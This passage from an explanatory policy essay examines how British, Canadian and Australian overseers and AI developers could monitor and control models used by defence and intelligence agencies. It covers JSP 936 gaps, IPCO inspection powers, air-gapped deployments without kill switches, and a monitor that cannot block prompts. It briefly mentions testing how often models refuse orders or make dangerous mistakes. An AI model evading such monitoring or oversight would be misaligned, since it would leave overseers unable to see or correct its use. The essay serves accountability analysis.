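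JSP 936 also covered the problem that Anthropic's foreign customers had in June 2026, 19 months before it happened. It says officials "should" check whether foreign export controls could stop the ministry from maintaining, modifying, upgrading or operating an AI system. That wording makes the check good practice rather than a requirement, for which JSP 936 uses "must".

The ministry may not have the contract terms it needs to apply these rules. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that some of JSP 936's central requirements, such as continued monitoring after delivery, had not yet become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not training data or model weights. Officials might therefore need information about a model the supplier has no duty to provide.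 JSP 936 allows for this by directing staff to find other ways to understand a system when they cannot have full visibility.

One alternative is to test the model from the outside. The ministry's AI Model Arena evaluates models in realistic missions and under hostile conditions. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Such tests could show how often a model refuses an order or makes a dangerous mistake, even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. But CSIS found that the Arena had not been made permanent and had no defined way to use its results in monitoring models after they enter service.

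JSP 936 has other gaps. It excludes common office tools when the risk is low, and it does not govern GCHQ, which is outside the Ministry of Defence. Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for military AI projects.

### Who can inspect an intelligence agency's model?

In Britain, judicial commissioners at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) review the most intrusive surveillance warrants and inspect how agencies use their powers. IPCO's inspection and authorisation powers cover more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The Investigatory Powers Act lets the commissioners demand documents and access to an agency's systems. They could probably read GCHQ's copy of a contract with an AI developer,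 examine the prompts its analysts typed and ask staff to demonstrate the model.

These powers depend on what GCHQ is doing. If its analysts used a model to sort intercepted messages, the commissioners could examine that use as part of the surveillance. They would have less reason to inspect a model that drafted policy papers or helped the armed forces plan a strike. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has a broader remit that includes the agencies' spending and policies, but ministers can withhold sensitive material from it.

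Canada and Australia have overseers with similarly strong powers. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can see almost any information CSE holds, except cabinet secrets. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner reviews ministers' authorisations for foreign intelligence and cyber defence before they take effect. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can enter ASD's premises and compel people to produce documents or answer questions during an inquiry.

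Any of these bodies would find it harder to learn how a developer trained its model. An agency can hand over only what it has, and the training records of an American model are usually in the United States. Inspectors could see that a model kept missing a certain kind of message but not be able to find out why.

They also need technical skill. IPCO gets advice from a technology panel of six experts, including academics and former spies, according to Computer Weekly. IPCO's public reporting is slow. Its *Annual Reports* lists the latest report, which covers 2024, as published in December 2025. At that pace, the report on surveillance in 2026 would come out in late 2027, by which time the agencies could have replaced the models they were using.

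### What a developer can see and switch off

OpenAI designed its Pentagon deal so that it could enforce its own limits. The models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates, and its security-cleared staff help the government use the models. OpenAI refused to put models on "edge devices", such as computers aboard a drone, partly because the military might use them in autonomous weapons. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It is not known whether an allied agency has a similar arrangement.

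A developer has much less control over its model on an air-gapped network. In April 2026 Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reported that Anthropic also said it could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no "kill switch".

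Anthropic had an obvious motive to say this, since it was trying to show that it posed no threat to military operations. But its claim fits the undisputed evidence about Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block prompts or send its findings to the company. The appeals court nevertheless accepted in September that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. Both can be true, because a developer still decides how to train its next model even if it cannot change one that is already installed.

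Google would have little remote control over a British or Australian system running on its air-gapped cloud. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes new software arriving on a portable drive. A Google data sheet lists audit logs, which record what users do, but these stay on the customer's site unless someone exports them. If Google operates the site, its security-cleared staff might notice a problem, though secrecy rules could stop them from telling their colleagues.

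Refusals trained into a model's weights are the developer's most durable safeguard on such a network, because they work without a connection. They are also crude, since a model cannot reliably determine whether a list of phone numbers belongs to terrorists or journalists, or whether a warrant covers the search. If the developer trains the model to refuse every such request, the agency will want a different model, but without that training the contract may forbid a misuse that the developer cannot detect.

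OpenAI's principles state that government overseers should be able to see how agencies use AI in high-risk deployments, with help from audit logs or automated misuse detection where the risk warrants it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its own visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings.

In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised overseers $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products. The company also plans to test tools that let reviewers trace an AI-assisted decision through the model's inputs, outputs and use of other software. The overseers would control the evidence and findings, and OpenAI would not see them.

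This could be useful to IPCO or its Canadian and Australian counterparts, which seem eligible as democratic oversight bodies, although OpenAI named none of them. A reviewer who can search thousands of prompts will find more than a reviewer who reads a small sample. But $5 million is not much for all such bodies, especially compared with the $1 billion OpenAI committed to cyber defenders a few weeks later. Overseers would also rely on a supplier to help them examine how agencies use its products. OpenAI plans to make the tools work with other developers' models where feasible, which would reduce that dependence.

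### Who should decide?

OpenAI argues that "accountable democratic institutions", rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. This argument is especially strong when an American company's customer is an allied government, because British voters, for example, can remove a government that abuses its surveillance powers but have no say in a usage policy written in San Francisco. A company's limits could also conflict with a lawful military need during an operation, as Hogan Lovells explored in a fictional case study.

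Critics of the Pentagon deals doubt that the law is ready to replace developers' limits. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's Pentagon agreement. He complained that it relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Secrecy also weakens the democratic argument, because voters cannot punish misuse they never hear about.

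Developers have the best claim to set limits where they know something that governments do not. If a company's tests show that its model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks, the company has good reason to refuse to supply the model for targeting, even if the customer's lawyers approve. Developers have no comparable expertise in whether Britain should monitor a particular group. Parliament and the judicial commissioners are better placed to decide that, provided they know what the agencies are doing.

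Developers already make political choices about their customers. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Under its principles, OpenAI leaves most decisions to democratic governments, but it still decides which governments qualify and what counts as "appropriate" human judgment.

An ally that uses a model through the developer's cloud has to accept those decisions or find another supplier, but one that has installed the model on its own systems can largely ignore them. If its government believes its own institutions should set the limits, it needs inspectors with the access and skill to find out what the model has done.
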